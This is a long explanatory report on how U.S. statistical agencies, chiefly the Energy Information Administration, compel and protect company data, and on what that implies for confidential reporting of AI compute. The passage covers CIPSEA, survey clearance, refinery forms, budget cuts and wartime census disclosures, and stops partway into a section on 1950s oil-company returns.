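# Statistical Agencies as Models for Mandatory Data Collection on AI

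## What statistical agencies do and how they compel answers

A statistical agency is a government body whose main job is to collect data and publish statistics, not to make or enforce policy. Most countries have at least one. The United States has more than a dozen, including the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Energy Information Administration (EIA), which tracks the production, storage and use of oil, gas, coal and electricity. Legislators, central banks, traders and researchers rely on the figures. Much of the data comes from companies, often through mandatory surveys, which the chosen companies must answer by law, with penalties for refusing. A company or facility that answers is called a respondent. Company-level data are the answers of a single respondent, as opposed to the totals that the agency publishes.

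Some proposals for overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) would copy this arrangement. Developers and data center owners would report in confidence on the computing power they hold and the models they train with it, and an agency would publish totals. Whether that would work depends on what the agency can demand, what it must keep secret and who else can see the answers.

### Statistics, regulation and policy

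The U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* (2022) defines a statistical agency as a part of the executive branch that mostly collects, compiles, processes or analyses information for statistical purposes, and that the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, has designated as one. Each agency must publish relevant and timely statistics, keep them accurate and objective, and protect the trust of the people and companies that supply the data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation*, these duties first appeared in an OMB directive, and Congress later wrote them into law.

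A regulator also collects data from companies, but it uses the data to make decisions about particular companies, such as whether to license or fine them. A policy office gathers information to recommend what the government should do. EIA does neither job, although it is part of the Department of Energy, which also has offices that do both.

The legal boundary depends on how officials use the data. A statistical purpose is the description, estimation or analysis of groups without identifying their members. A nonstatistical purpose is any other use of identifiable data, including administrative, regulatory, law-enforcement or judicial use that affects the rights, privileges or benefits of one respondent. Taxation and licensing are nonstatistical, as is releasing a company's confidential answers in response to a freedom-of-information request. An agency that averages the electricity use of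 a hundred data centers has a statistical purpose, but an official who uses one center's figure from the same file to refuse it a permit does not.

A company's answer can be identifiable even without the company's name. Congress defined "identifiable form" to include any representation from which someone could reasonably infer the respondent's identity, directly or indirectly. If only companies A and B make a product and an agency publishes their combined output, A can subtract its own output to find B's. When one company accounts for most of a total, readers can use the total to estimate that company's answer. Agencies use disclosure limitation methods, the simplest of which is withholding the figure, to stop readers from working out one company's answer from a published total. Agencies have to withhold more figures when there are fewer companies.

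### How a mandatory survey proceeds

A statistical agency needs a statute to make a survey mandatory. The authority for EIA's monthly survey of oil refineries, Form EIA-810, is the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974. *Survey Forms*, EIA's catalogue, lists the same Act as the authority for most of the agency's other questionnaires.

The agency then needs a list of who must answer, which statisticians call the frame. Refineries are easy to list. EIA's *Explanatory Notes* put their number at 129 in January 2023, including idle plants, and EIA keeps the list current by checking the monthly returns and the trade press. In industries with many small firms, EIA sets a size threshold for reporting. Coal mining companies must answer the annual production survey if they owned a mine that produced at least 25,000 short tons, or 10,000 for anthracite. Factories must answer the quarterly coal survey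 if they burn more than 1,000 short tons a year.

An agency next needs paperwork clearance. Under the regulations implementing the Paperwork Reduction Act, in the eCFR's *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995), it must get OMB's approval before it puts identical questions to ten or more persons or companies within twelve months, even if answering is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information* (2024) attributes the Act's passage in 1980 and renewal in 1995 partly to Congress's worry that agencies were making businesses and individuals spend too much time on forms.

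The ten-person threshold matters for AI because an agency might want to question only a few developers. Sending questions to fewer than ten companies does not necessarily avoid clearance. Separately incorporated subsidiaries count as separate persons if the agency can expect the questions to reach them, and under the regulations, any survey of all or most of an industry is presumed to involve ten or more persons. Questions to a specific company during an investigation are exempt, as are intelligence activities, but neither is a statistical survey.

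The ordinary procedure has two rounds of public comment. The agency drafts its questions, publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official gazette, and gives the public 60 days to respond. It considers the comments, publishes a second notice with a 30-day comment period and sends the package to OMB. Most agencies allow six to nine months for this, according to *PRA approval process*, a guide that OMB's reviewing office maintains. In an emergency, OMB can shorten or waive public comment.

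EIA's proposed annual survey of energy use in manufacturing, Form EIA-847, went through both rounds. EIA's *Agency Information Collection Extension with changes* opened the 60-day period. In the second notice, published in May (Federal Register, 2026), EIA estimated the burden at 4,500 respondents and 8,484 hours a year, a little under two hours each, at a total cost of $805,895. EIA said its existing survey of manufacturers runs only every four years, and it needed a smaller set of figures in between to update its national energy model. The new form has about 60 questions, compared with more than 250 on the existing survey.

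Industry uses the comment period to contest the need for a question as well as its cost. In 2008 EIA proposed adding a section on outages to its refinery form, and NPRA, the refiners' trade association, objected. NPRA's *Comments on Reporting of Refinery Outages* (2008) said there was "no compelling need" for the agency to collect such data. NPRA's members owned or operated virtually all US refining capacity, so EIA was hearing from almost everyone it planned to survey. An AI survey would probably face the same situation, since a few companies would be both its respondents and its best-informed critics.

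OMB then judges whether the survey is the least burdensome way to get the information, whether it duplicates something the agency could obtain elsewhere, and whether it has "practical utility", meaning actual and not merely theoretical usefulness. An agency must show a substantial need or a statutory requirement to collect answers more often than quarterly, as EIA does from refineries, to pledge confidentiality that no statute or regulation supports, or to demand trade secrets without procedures to protect them. When a statute specifically mandates a survey, OMB has to treat the survey as necessary, though it can still question the details that the law left to the agency.

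OMB has 60 days to decide. If it doesn't respond in time, the agency can request a control number valid for up to one year, and OMB must issue it. Ordinary approval lasts up to three years, after which the agency must reapply. The control number appears on the form. If a survey lacks a valid number, a company that ignores it has a complete defense against any penalty, unless a statute directly imposes the duty to report.

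Collection is the more routine part. In the 2026 draft instructions for EIA's *Monthly Refinery Report*, refiners upload a spreadsheet by the 20th of the following month, a task that EIA expects to take 4.16 hours. For each product they report stocks, receipts, inputs, production, shipments, and fuel use and losses. Most lines have to balance:

beginning stocks + receipts − inputs + production − shipments − fuel use and losses = ending stocks

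If a refinery misreports one quantity, its figures usually won't balance, so EIA can catch many errors without a site visit. A dishonest company could still pass this check by altering two entries consistently. Refiners must resubmit when they find an error of more than 5 percent, and they can explain unusual figures in a comment box. EIA staff can ask follow-up questions to clarify an answer without further clearance from OMB.

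After checking the returns, EIA publishes a summary. A refiner that does not file faces a civil penalty of up to $13,273 a day for each violation, or about $4.8 million for failing to file one form for a full year. That is not much money to a large oil company, so the government's power to ask a court to order the company to report may matter more. Knowingly filing false figures is a separate crime.

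### What CIPSEA forbids

Congress passed the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) in 2002, after a series of disputes over whether other parts of the government could obtain confidential returns, and re-enacted it in 2018 legislation. Its premise is that respondents answer fully only if they trust the agency, and Congress found that declining trust in confidentiality makes statistics less accurate and less complete. OMB's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units*, the 2024 regulation that implements the agencies' duties, has the same premise. Agencies need this trust even when they can penalize companies for not answering, because a company that must file can still file carelessly, and the agency can't check everything.

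The Act covers information that an agency acquires under a pledge of confidentiality and for exclusively statistical purposes. The agency's staff may use the information only for those purposes. The agency may not disclose it in identifiable form for any other use unless the respondent gives informed consent, the head of the agency approves, and no other law prohibits the disclosure. A regulator therefore cannot get a company's answers without the company's consent, even if it has a good reason for wanting them.

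These rules bind the agency's officers, employees and agents. Agents include contractors, university researchers and staff of other government bodies who do statistical work under the agency's control and agree in writing to obey the law. Anyone in these groups who has sworn to observe the limits commits a class E felony if they willfully disclose protected information to a person or agency not entitled to it, knowing that the law prohibits this. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a fine of $250,000, or both. The criminal provision contains no penalty for an official in another department who asks for the data.

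There are exceptions. Where a statute penalizes false statistical information, an agency may give a company's false answers to law enforcement for prosecution. Congress keeps any authority it has to obtain data for a statistical purpose, including oversight of the agency's statistical work. A statistical agency may also run surveys for nonstatistical purposes where the law authorizes them, provided that it keeps those data clearly distinct and warns the public before collecting them.

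CIPSEA overrides several energy statutes that would otherwise let other officials obtain company-level data, but only for data that EIA has collected under a pledge of confidentiality and designated for exclusively statistical use. EIA therefore has to decide survey by survey whether to collect data on those terms.

### Who can see a refinery's return

The refinery form carries no such pledge. Each month EIA learns how much crude oil a named refinery processed, how much of its capacity stood idle, how sulfurous its crude was and how much gasoline it had in storage. EIA publishes industry totals and each refinery's distillation capacity, which it treats as non-confidential. It protects the other answers from public release only so far as the exemptions in freedom-of-information law and the Trade Secrets Act allow.

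That protection does not extend to the rest of the government. The 1974 Act requires EIA to give company-level data to other federal agencies that request them for official use, and EIA warns refiners that officials may use their answers for regulation, law enforcement or court proceedings. Department of Energy offices also receive the data to plan for fuel emergencies, since a national total would help little if the problem were at one plant. EIA does not apply disclosure limitation to the published figures, so a knowledgeable reader can sometimes estimate what a large refiner reported.

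Form EIA-14, the refiners' monthly cost report, has an intermediate level of protection. EIA masks the published figures so that readers are very unlikely to identify a company, but other agencies can still get the company's answers and use them for regulation. Under a CIPSEA pledge, a regulator would see only the published statistics. Any of the three arrangements can be called "confidential", so a company would want to know which one applies before deciding how candidly to answer.

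### Compute, training runs and clusters

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Compute can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by the peak speed of each chip, the share of that speed actually achieved, and the running time. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at half that speed for 60 days, perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can observe compute more easily than the other ingredients of AI. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, while the specialized chips are physical objects, large numbers of them draw a lot of power, and a few firms dominate the key steps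 in making them.

A training run fits an AI model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior, to data. For the largest models, this occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The compute required depends on the size and structure of the model, the amount of data, and how many times the developer passes the data through the model. Developers then refine the model, for instance by training it further on human feedback, and deploy it by running many copies to serve users. A survey would have to define where a run ends, because a developer that counted only the first stage would report less compute than one that also counted refinement. Training compute is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Sastry and colleagues point out that better algorithms get more from the same compute and that some specialized systems perform impressively with far less.

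A cluster is a group of chips that works as a single system. The chips usually sit together in a large data center, because spreading them out slows the traffic between them, but Sastry and colleagues count geographically scattered chips as one cluster if they function as one. If the company that owns a cluster rents it to others, the owner knows how many chips there are and how much electricity they use, while the tenant knows which model it is training and for how long. A report from only one of them would be incomplete, which is presumably why Sastry and colleagues discuss reporting by cloud providers as well as by AI developers.

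Governments mostly lack regular, comparable data on how many AI chips each company controls, how it divides them between training and serving users, how large its biggest training runs are, and when the next one will start. Some laws attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, but rules for individual models do not describe the industry as a whole. Even electricity use is poorly measured. In a letter that Senator Elizabeth Warren released in April, EIA (2026) described voluntary pilot studies to find out which questions would produce good data from data centers, with a mandatory survey to follow. The agency had not announced such a plan before, according to Warren's office in *Energy Information Administration announces plans for a mandatory data center survey* (2026).

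Companies have reasons to keep these facts secret. Sastry and colleagues list the leakage of sensitive strategic and commercial information among the main risks of governing AI through compute. A rival that knew the size and timing of a training run could guess its cost and the release date of the next model, and a list of clusters would interest thieves and foreign intelligence services. A company may also expect that figures it reports for statistics will be used against it in a license condition or a lawsuit. A pledge not to share the figures with regulators would address that last worry, but it would also deny regulators the company-level data they may most want. The question for each agency that has tried something similar is whether one body can compel the data, keep them secret and still be useful to policymakers.

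## The Energy Information Administration

EIA protects some surveys much better than others partly because Congress wrote the agency's powers in stages during the 1970s, first to manage an oil shortage and then to produce energy figures that people would believe.

### The oil embargo and the first reporting laws

In October 1973, after war broke out between Israel and its neighbors, Arab oil producers stopped shipping oil to the United States. In December President Richard Nixon set up the Federal Energy Office to control oil and gasoline prices and to divide the remaining supply among buyers. The office began allocating fuel in January 1974, while it was still planning its data collection. According to *The Federal Energy Administration* (Anders, 1980), a history written for the Department of Energy, the government had incomplete information on oil reserves, on stocks further down the supply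 chain and on consumption.

Much of what officials did know came from the oil companies and their trade associations. The companies faced price controls and had an interest in how severe the shortage looked, so many people doubted their figures. The U.S. Congress' *Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974* (1974) therefore gave the government a year to produce "a complete and independent analysis of actual oil and gas reserves". Congress assigned the data collection for that study to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law.

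The Act replaced the Federal Energy Office with a temporary agency, the Federal Energy Administration, which could demand reports from businesses in "any phase of energy supply or major energy consumption". The words "major energy consumption" cover far more than oil companies, and EIA relied on the same authority in 2024 when it surveyed cryptocurrency miners.

About six weeks later Congress passed another reporting law, the Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act. It required energy companies to report at least every ninety days and the agency to publish figures every quarter. Those figures had to include, for each refinery, how much crude oil it processed, what share of its capacity it used and how much of each product it made. A company could keep an answer confidential only by satisfying the agency that publication would reveal trade secrets or other proprietary information.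 Even then, the Attorney General, the FTC, Congress and several other bodies could obtain it.

Congress granted the powers in this law for an emergency and originally set them to expire in mid-1975. It later moved the date to the end of 1979, then made the powers permanent in 1978, about four years after granting them.

### Separating statistics from price controls

The Federal Energy Administration collected data from companies that it also regulated. It ran the oil price controls and audited companies for violations, finding $459.1 million worth by September 1976, according to Anders. Companies therefore reported their costs and stocks to their own auditor, which gave them a reason to be careful about what they disclosed. The agency also promoted government policies, such as the plan to end dependence on foreign oil, so outsiders could suspect it of choosing figures that supported those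 policies.

In August 1976 Congress responded to concerns about the objectivity of energy data by moving data collection to a new Office of Energy Information and Analysis within the agency. The President appointed the office's director, subject to Senate confirmation. Congress's findings, which the U.S. Code reproduces, stated that energy decisions should rest on "adequate, accurate, comparable, coordinated, and credible energy information".

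Several duties from that law still shape EIA. The office had to build the technical capability to verify what companies submitted. It had to publish documentation for its statistics and forecasts and audit its methods periodically. It had to give any energy information it held to any congressional committee that asked, and the committee could then treat the information as its own property, subject to the rules of the House or Senate. Congress also prohibited any requirement that another official approve the office's statistical and forecasting reports before publication.

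The office lasted only about a year in that form. President Jimmy Carter proposed merging the government's energy agencies, and in August 1977 he signed the law that created the Department of Energy, which opened on October 1. The data office became the core of EIA, while the price controls went to another part of the department, the Economic Regulatory Administration.

### What the independence clause covers

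The 1977 law, in the U.S. Code's *Energy Information Administration* section, provides that the Administrator "shall not be required to obtain the approval of any other officer or employee" of the department to collect or analyze information. Publication has wider protection, because no federal officer or employee can require advance approval of the substance of EIA's statistical or forecasting reports. The law therefore gives neither the Secretary of Energy nor the White House the power to hold back a forecast of higher gasoline prices.

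The 2024 edition of *The Nation's Data at Risk*, the American Statistical Association's review of the federal statistical agencies, found that EIA had the strongest legal protection of its autonomy among the 13 principal agencies. It also credited the Department of Energy with respecting that autonomy in practice.

The clause, however, exempts EIA's data collection only from approval by Department of Energy officials. EIA still needs paperwork clearance for its surveys from OMB, which is outside the department. The clause protects the contents of EIA's reports, but it does not protect the Administrator's job or the agency's staff or budget.

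The President appoints the Administrator and the Senate confirms the choice. Only three federal statistical agencies fill their top post this way, according to the American Statistical Association. The law requires someone specially qualified by professional background to manage an energy information system, but the President can remove the Administrator at will. The appointment process has left gaps between administrations at EIA. Joseph DeCarolis left when the Biden administration ended in January 2025, and his successor, Tristan Abbey, took the oath on September 25, about eight months later.

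The Department of Energy requests EIA's funding as part of its own budget. Congress anticipated that a department might underfund an office whose figures it disliked. The 1976 law requires the budget request to identify the data office's share and to state any difference between that amount and what the office's head believes it needs. The 1977 law extended this requirement to EIA. Congress can therefore learn when the Administrator wanted more money, but it is not required to provide it.

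For companies, the most important limit on EIA's separation from the rest of the Department of Energy is that other offices may obtain their returns. On request, the Administrator must promptly give any other office in the department information that EIA holds under the 1977 law, and the requesting office decides whether the information relates to its functions. In 1977 those offices included the Economic Regulatory Administration, which enforced price controls. Its officials could no longer shape the statistics, but they could still request the returns. Since Congress passed CIPSEA in 2002, other offices' access to returns has depended on whether EIA gave respondents a CIPSEA pledge.

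The Secretary also retains the power to gather energy data. The Secretary must delegate this power to the Administrator, but the delegation may be nonexclusive, so another office in the department could in principle run its own survey. If an AI statistics agency sat inside a larger department that could collect the same facts elsewhere under weaker secrecy rules, developers would have less reason to trust the agency's promise of secrecy.

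### The power to compel answers

Under the 1974 Act, EIA's Administrator can order a company to file reports or answer specific questions, under oath if necessary. To check the answers, officials can visit business premises at reasonable times, take an inventory of fuel, test samples, copy records and question people. The Administrator can also subpoena witnesses and documents.

These powers resemble a regulator's more than a statistician's, probably because Congress first gave them to an agency that was policing oil prices. They could be useful for AI, because an agency that surveys companies about how many chips they own may eventually need to count the chips. Without a right of entry, it would have to accept a company's figure or compare it with figures from suppliers and landlords.

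The fines were modest from the start. In 1974 Congress set a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation and a fine of up to $5,000 for each willful one, according to the U.S. Code. Annual inflation adjustments have since raised the civil penalty to the current $13,273, set for 2025 in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2024).

Penalties did not increase for 2026. The law ties each year's adjustment to the consumer price index for the previous October, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not produce the October 2025 figure because of a government shutdown. OMB director Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts because the law provides no alternative calculation.

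EIA has to go through the Attorney General to get a court order against a company that refuses to answer. It therefore needs the cooperation of the Justice Department, which is part of the same administration and may have other priorities. If the company still refuses after the order, a judge can punish it for contempt.

Congress put some limits on the reporting burden. The Administrator must consider a company's size and, as far as practicable, avoid overly burdensome reporting by small businesses. The 1976 law also required the data office to review energy surveys across the government and avoid duplication.

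### The main forms

As of 2024, EIA ran about 60 surveys and published more than 400 reports a year. Its petroleum surveys are among the most frequent. According to EIA, they consist of seven weekly surveys, eight monthly ones, an annual survey of refineries and a standby survey for emergencies. They cover oil from import and storage through refining to the terminals that supply distributors. EIA's *Supporting Statement for Petroleum Supply Reporting System* (2026) lists separate weekly forms for refineries, product pipelines, crude oil stocks, imports, bulk terminals, natural gas liquids, and oxygenates (fuel additives such as ethanol).

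EIA draws its weekly refinery sample from the refineries that file the monthly report. The weekly figures come out sooner, but the monthly ones cover more respondents and include more detail. Traders act on the weekly figures within minutes, while analysts who need accuracy wait for the monthly ones. An agency surveying AI compute would face a similar choice between speed and completeness, since chip fleets and training plans can change considerably within a year.

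EIA runs ten electricity surveys, which go to nearly 30,000 respondents, counting a power plant twice if it files two forms. EIA (2025) estimated that the surveys drew 101,177 responses a year, took companies 251,092 hours (about two and a half hours a response) and cost them $23.9 million. For comparison, EIA's own budget was $135 million.

Three of the electricity surveys have features that matter for AI:

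- The annual generator report, Form EIA-860, asks about power plants that do not exist yet. Owners must report planned generators that they expect to begin operating within as much as ten years, depending on the type of plant. A monthly form updates the plans that fall due within the next year. EIA therefore already collects companies' investment plans in advance, as an AI agency might want to do with clusters and training runs.
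- Small electricity sellers file a short form, EIA-861S, in most years and the full one only once every eight years. EIA uses the full answers to estimate what it did not ask in between.
- Form EIA-930 collects hourly data from the 63 balancing authorities in the contiguous United States, the organizations that keep supply and demand for electricity matched within their areas. The data include demand, forecast demand, generation and flows to neighboring areas.

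EIA designed most of these surveys itself under its general powers, but Congress ordered some individually. In 1986, for example, Congress required EIA to survey energy use in manufacturing every three years. Congress changed the interval to two years in 1992, back to three in 1996 and to four in 2014.

Under the 1977 law, the Administrator also had to designate "major energy-producing companies" and require each to file a financial report at least once a year, in a format that allowed comparison between companies. The reports had to cover revenues, profits, cash flow and investment, and support analysis of competition in the industry. A government that wanted to follow a handful of AI developers could use a similar design. It would then be monitoring specific companies more than sampling an industry, and would have trouble publishing much from the reports without revealing who had filed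 them.

### How protection differs from form to form

Confidentiality rules vary across EIA's surveys. Under the 1977 law, EIA must give the public information on request unless a freedom-of-information exemption applies. A company's protection therefore depends on which exemption its answers qualify for, on any statute specific to the survey, and on whether EIA gave it a CIPSEA pledge.

The electricity forms are among EIA's most open. EIA publishes most of the data from its generator report by plant, with the owner's name, and publishes hourly grid data for each balancing authority. Many electricity companies are regulated monopolies that already disclose a great deal, and grid planners need to know about specific plants. The generator survey works even though rivals can look up each other's generators.

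The refinery report, Form EIA-810, has an intermediate level of confidentiality. The public cannot see most of the answers, but other federal agencies can request them. The 1974 Act also provides for disclosure to congressional committees on request and to courts under a court order. The Justice Department's antitrust lawyers are among the officials who have asked EIA for company-level data.

The CIPSEA forms have the strongest protection. One is Form EIA-863, which identifies companies that sell petroleum products so that EIA can choose samples for other surveys. In 2017 EIA filed new instructions for the form as part of a revision of its confidentiality pledge. The pledge changed because Congress had authorized the Department of Homeland Security to monitor traffic on federal networks for cyberattacks, so statistical agencies could no longer promise without qualification that only their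 own staff and agents would see the data.

Congress has occasionally required confidentiality protections when ordering a particular survey. The manufacturing survey and a monthly survey of renewable fuels must each be "designed to protect the confidentiality of individual responses". The same law contains no such instruction for the refinery report.

| Form | Respondents | What the public sees | Who else can obtain a company's answers |
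|---|---|---|---|
| EIA-860, generators | Power plant owners | Most answers, plant by plant | Anyone, for the published answers |
| EIA-930, hourly grid data | Balancing authorities | Figures for each authority | Anyone, for the published answers |
| EIA-810, refineries | Refinery operators | Totals without disclosure limitation, and each refinery's distillation capacity | Federal agencies, congressional committees and courts |
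| EIA-14, refiners' costs | Refiners | Totals with disclosure limitation | Federal agencies, which may use them for regulation |
| EIA-863, fuel sellers | Companies that sell petroleum products | No answers in identifiable form | No one for nonstatistical purposes without the company's consent |

EIA does not apply disclosure limitation to the refinery totals or the other figures in the *Petroleum Supply Monthly* and *Petroleum Supply Annual*, its main reports on oil stocks, production, imports and refining. In a notice on its petroleum forms, EIA (2012) planned to stop masking regional figures for biodiesel production and stocks, to be consistent with its policy for everything else in the two reports. In the same notice, it planned to release each refinery's monthly distillation data and the capacity of ethanol and biodiesel plants in identifiable form.

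EIA probably adopted the policy for petroleum in the first place because masking would ruin the figures. EIA divides the country into five petroleum regions, and some have few refineries. If it withheld the total for one region, readers could work it out by subtracting the other four from the national figure, so EIA would have to withhold a second region too. It would have to do this for each product every month, and traders and emergency planners would lose the regional detail they need most.

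Congress also favored openness in energy data long before CIPSEA. In 1974 it required quarterly figures for each refinery, and in 1976 it allowed the data office to organize its published information by company. Oil refiners have filed under these conditions for decades, which is some evidence that a concentrated industry can tolerate imperfect secrecy. But a refinery's size and location are visible from the road, and outsiders can judge its output fairly well. AI developers have more to hide, because a rival cannot easily see how much of a cluster a company is using for its next model.

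### Catching errors by balancing supply against use

The refinery form makes each plant's figures balance, as the previous section described. EIA applies the same idea to the whole country. Crude oil that comes out of the ground or off a ship must go into a refinery, leave the country or stay in storage. Different companies report different parts of this chain, so the agency can compare their answers without visiting anyone. It calls the amount left over the adjustment:

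adjustment = (refinery inputs + exports + increase in stocks) − (production + imports)

Suppose that in one week the country produces 12.3 million barrels of oil a day and imports 6.3 million, for a total supply of 18.6 million. Refineries use 15.0 million barrels a day, exporters ship 3.6 million, and stocks grow by 1.0 million (7 million over the week), for a total of 19.6 million. The adjustment is the difference, 1.0 million barrels a day that companies used, exported or stored but that no one reported producing or importing. A negative adjustment would mean that reported supply exceeded known uses.

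Some of the adjustment is ordinary noise. For example, a tanker may unload just before one company takes its weekly reading and just after another does. Production is also a weak point in the weekly calculation, because none of the seven weekly petroleum forms covers crude oil production and EIA uses its own estimate instead. According to a notice in EIA's *Crude Oil Stocks for Week Ending January 09 2026* (2026), the agency checks this estimate every month against the *Petroleum Supply Monthly* and other recent data. If the difference is large, EIA may reset the weekly estimate.

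Errors that persist in one direction are more informative. In some weeks of early 2023 the adjustment reached roughly 2 million barrels a day, while refineries were using about 15 million. Traders complained that they could not tell whether the oil market was short of supply or the statistics were wrong. EIA investigated and traced much of the gap to companies blending lighter liquids, including some from natural gas processing, into crude oil. Refiners and exporters reported the whole mixture as crude, but producers had reported only part of it as crude.

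The same blending also distorted EIA's consumption figures. EIA calculates consumption of many petroleum products from the amount that leaves the supply system, so when a company blended a barrel of light liquid into crude, EIA counted that barrel as consumed. As a result, reported consumption of the lighter liquids was too high and reported crude supply was too low.

In 2023 EIA began to publish the blended volumes as a separate item, transfers to crude oil supply. This moved a known flow out of the adjustment, so the remainder became a better measure of real error. The problem could have occurred even if every company reported honestly, because the forms did not reflect changes in what companies were doing. EIA discovered this because the totals no longer agreed.

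Balancing is a limited check on honesty because it shows only the net size of the errors, not which company made them, and large errors in opposite directions can cancel out. It works best when companies with different interests report both ends of a transaction. A refiner that understated its use of crude would leave some oil unaccounted for, because importers and storage companies file their own reports. A single company that owned the wells, ships, tanks and refineries could make false figures agree.

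That condition is awkward for AI because some companies design their own chips, own data centers and train models. An agency could still compare their reports with chip manufacturers' sales and electricity suppliers' records, but only if it could obtain both.

### Budget and staff since 2025

EIA was short of money before its recent losses. The American Statistical Association found that EIA's budget lost 14 percent of its purchasing power between fiscal years 2009 and 2024. The agency suspended one report on fuel suppliers and part of the data collection for its monthly report on petroleum prices and sales. It also delayed its survey of energy use in commercial buildings. Meanwhile, Congress gave the agency more work without funding it, notably collecting new data on the electricity grid under the 2021 infrastructure law.

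EIA's budget stayed at $135 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and the President requested the same amount for 2026, but its staff shrank. The 2025 edition of the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* estimated that EIA had lost 35 percent of its staff since the 2024 fiscal year. The 2026 request provided for 246 people, about as many as remained at the end of fiscal 2025, which would imply around 380 before the cuts. EIA runs some 60 surveys, so 246 people is about four per survey, including those who produce forecasts.

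These figures are estimates. The association based much of its account on news reports and changes to release schedules, because statistical agencies were hesitant or not allowed to talk to outsiders. It nevertheless downgraded its rating of EIA's resources from "challenging" to "weak". It also treated the staff cuts as a sign that the Department of Energy supported the agency less strongly than it had in 2024.

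The losses soon affected publications. EIA postponed its monthly report on solar panel shipments from March 2025 to May, postponed it again to July, and then removed it from the schedule. In August it proposed ending the underlying survey, Form EIA-63B, saying the data were no longer worth the burden of collecting and publishing them. It also dropped that year's report on oil storage capacity. The association expected it to cancel the 2025 edition of its *International Energy Outlook* because of staff losses. Reports on uranium, natural gas storage capacity and carbon dioxide emissions came out late.

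None of this required violating the independence clause. An administration that cannot edit a forecast can still leave the agency with too few people to produce it. A guaranteed number of staff or several years of funding in advance might therefore protect an AI agency's independence as much as a right to publish without approval.

EIA has kept its core petroleum surveys, and its April 2026 filing with OMB covered the full set of weekly and monthly forms. Abbey has also been looking for savings. In his first interview after his confirmation, reported in Axios' *New energy analysis boss plans data center info harvest*, he described considerable redundancy in the agency's products, such as three overlapping ones on natural gas. He called EIA "well resourced" but added that it would be good to be able to bring in new people. He also announced surveys of vanadium, zirconium and graphite, which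 he considered neglected, and several surveys of data centers. The smaller staff will have to design these surveys, obtain clearance for them and check the answers while running the existing ones.

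## Confidential returns sought by prosecutors and police

Antitrust lawyers can get a refinery's return from EIA on request. Other agencies have promised their respondents more secrecy, but investigators have still asked for the returns. The resulting disputes, from the 1940s to the early 1990s, explain much of what CIPSEA forbids and some of what it leaves open.

### Census answers in the Second World War

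The Census Bureau first promised secrecy to manufacturers, because it wanted full and accurate answers. A 1909 law restricted factory returns to statistical purposes, and in 1910 President William Howard Taft proclaimed that nobody could be harmed by answering the census. But the 1909 restriction did not cover households, and during the First World War officials used individual census answers to investigate and prosecute men who had not registered for the draft. Congress extended the protection to individuals in 1929.

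*Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) uses government archives to trace how officials got around the confidentiality of census answers. In 1939 the FBI proposed a bill to let itself and military intelligence see individual answers. The census director, William Lane Austin, opposed it, and President Franklin Roosevelt agreed not to send it to Congress. In early 1941 the administration forced Austin to retire. His successor, J. C. Capt, revived the proposal within days of his confirmation. The Senate passed a version that August, but a suspicious House committee did not act on it. After the United States entered the war, Capt suggested adding the provision to the Second War Powers Act, which Congress passed in March 1942.

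Section 1402 of that Act allowed the Secretary of Commerce, "notwithstanding any other provision of law", to give any record in the department's possession to any federal agency whose head asked for it in writing for use in the conduct of the war. This included answers that people and companies had already given under the 1929 promise. Congress let the section lapse in 1947.

Agencies running the war economy asked for business returns almost at once, and three of them made at least 31 requests from May to July 1942. Anderson and Seltzer documented nine disclosures in detail, dating from August 1942 to November 1945, and consider nine a minimum because the surviving records are incomplete. Five involved names and addresses, such as lists of department stores, hat shops and other retailers that the Treasury wanted so it could mail them war bond posters. The other four involved production figures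 for individual plants. Companies seem to have accepted these disclosures, perhaps because most were for procurement and planning and none involved a prosecution.

The Bureau also helped the government locate Japanese Americans, at first by giving the military population totals for small areas. These totals helped in moving Japanese Americans from the West Coast to inland camps. LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible* quotes Kenneth Prewitt, who headed the Bureau from 1998 to 2001, as saying that the figures identified no individual but showed which blocks to go to. The Bureau apologized for its part in 2000, according to History News Network's *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' individual data*.

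The Census Bureau continued to deny that it had released names. According to a statement of that position in *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, the 1942 Act had suspended confidentiality, but there was no evidence that anyone had released identifiable information because of it. Seltzer and Anderson produced such evidence in 2007. In August 1943 the Secret Service, investigating reported threats against Roosevelt, asked for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington, the Los Angeles Times (2007) reported. Census officials supplied the information seven days later, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*. Seltzer inferred from the speed that the Bureau already had a routine for such requests. One quick reply is weak evidence of a routine, but the researchers also found references to five later disclosures.

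Seltzer and Anderson concluded that the Bureau had broken no law, because the 1942 Act permitted the disclosure. They asked the Bureau to disavow its earlier denials, according to an announcement from Fordham University, where Seltzer worked. The announcement also mentioned a controversy in 2004, when reporters learned that the Bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security figures on people of Arab ancestry by zip code.

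A rule against releasing individual answers would have stopped the 1943 list, but not the block totals or the zip-code figures. AI statistics could have the same weakness, since a count of AI chips by county could reveal a county's only large data center.

### The oil companies' returns of the 1950s

In December 1942 Congress passed another law on sharing data, the Federal Reports Act, which did not lapse after the war. Statisticians wanted agencies to stop sending companies duplicate questionnaires, and the act let one agency pass confidential returns to another in certain cases. An agency could receive returns, for example, if it had the power to collect the same information itself, backed by criminal penalties. Statisticians took this to mean that two statistical agencies could share a survey. Lawyers at the FTC and in the Justice Department's antitrust division argued that it included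 them too, because they could subpoena the same facts.

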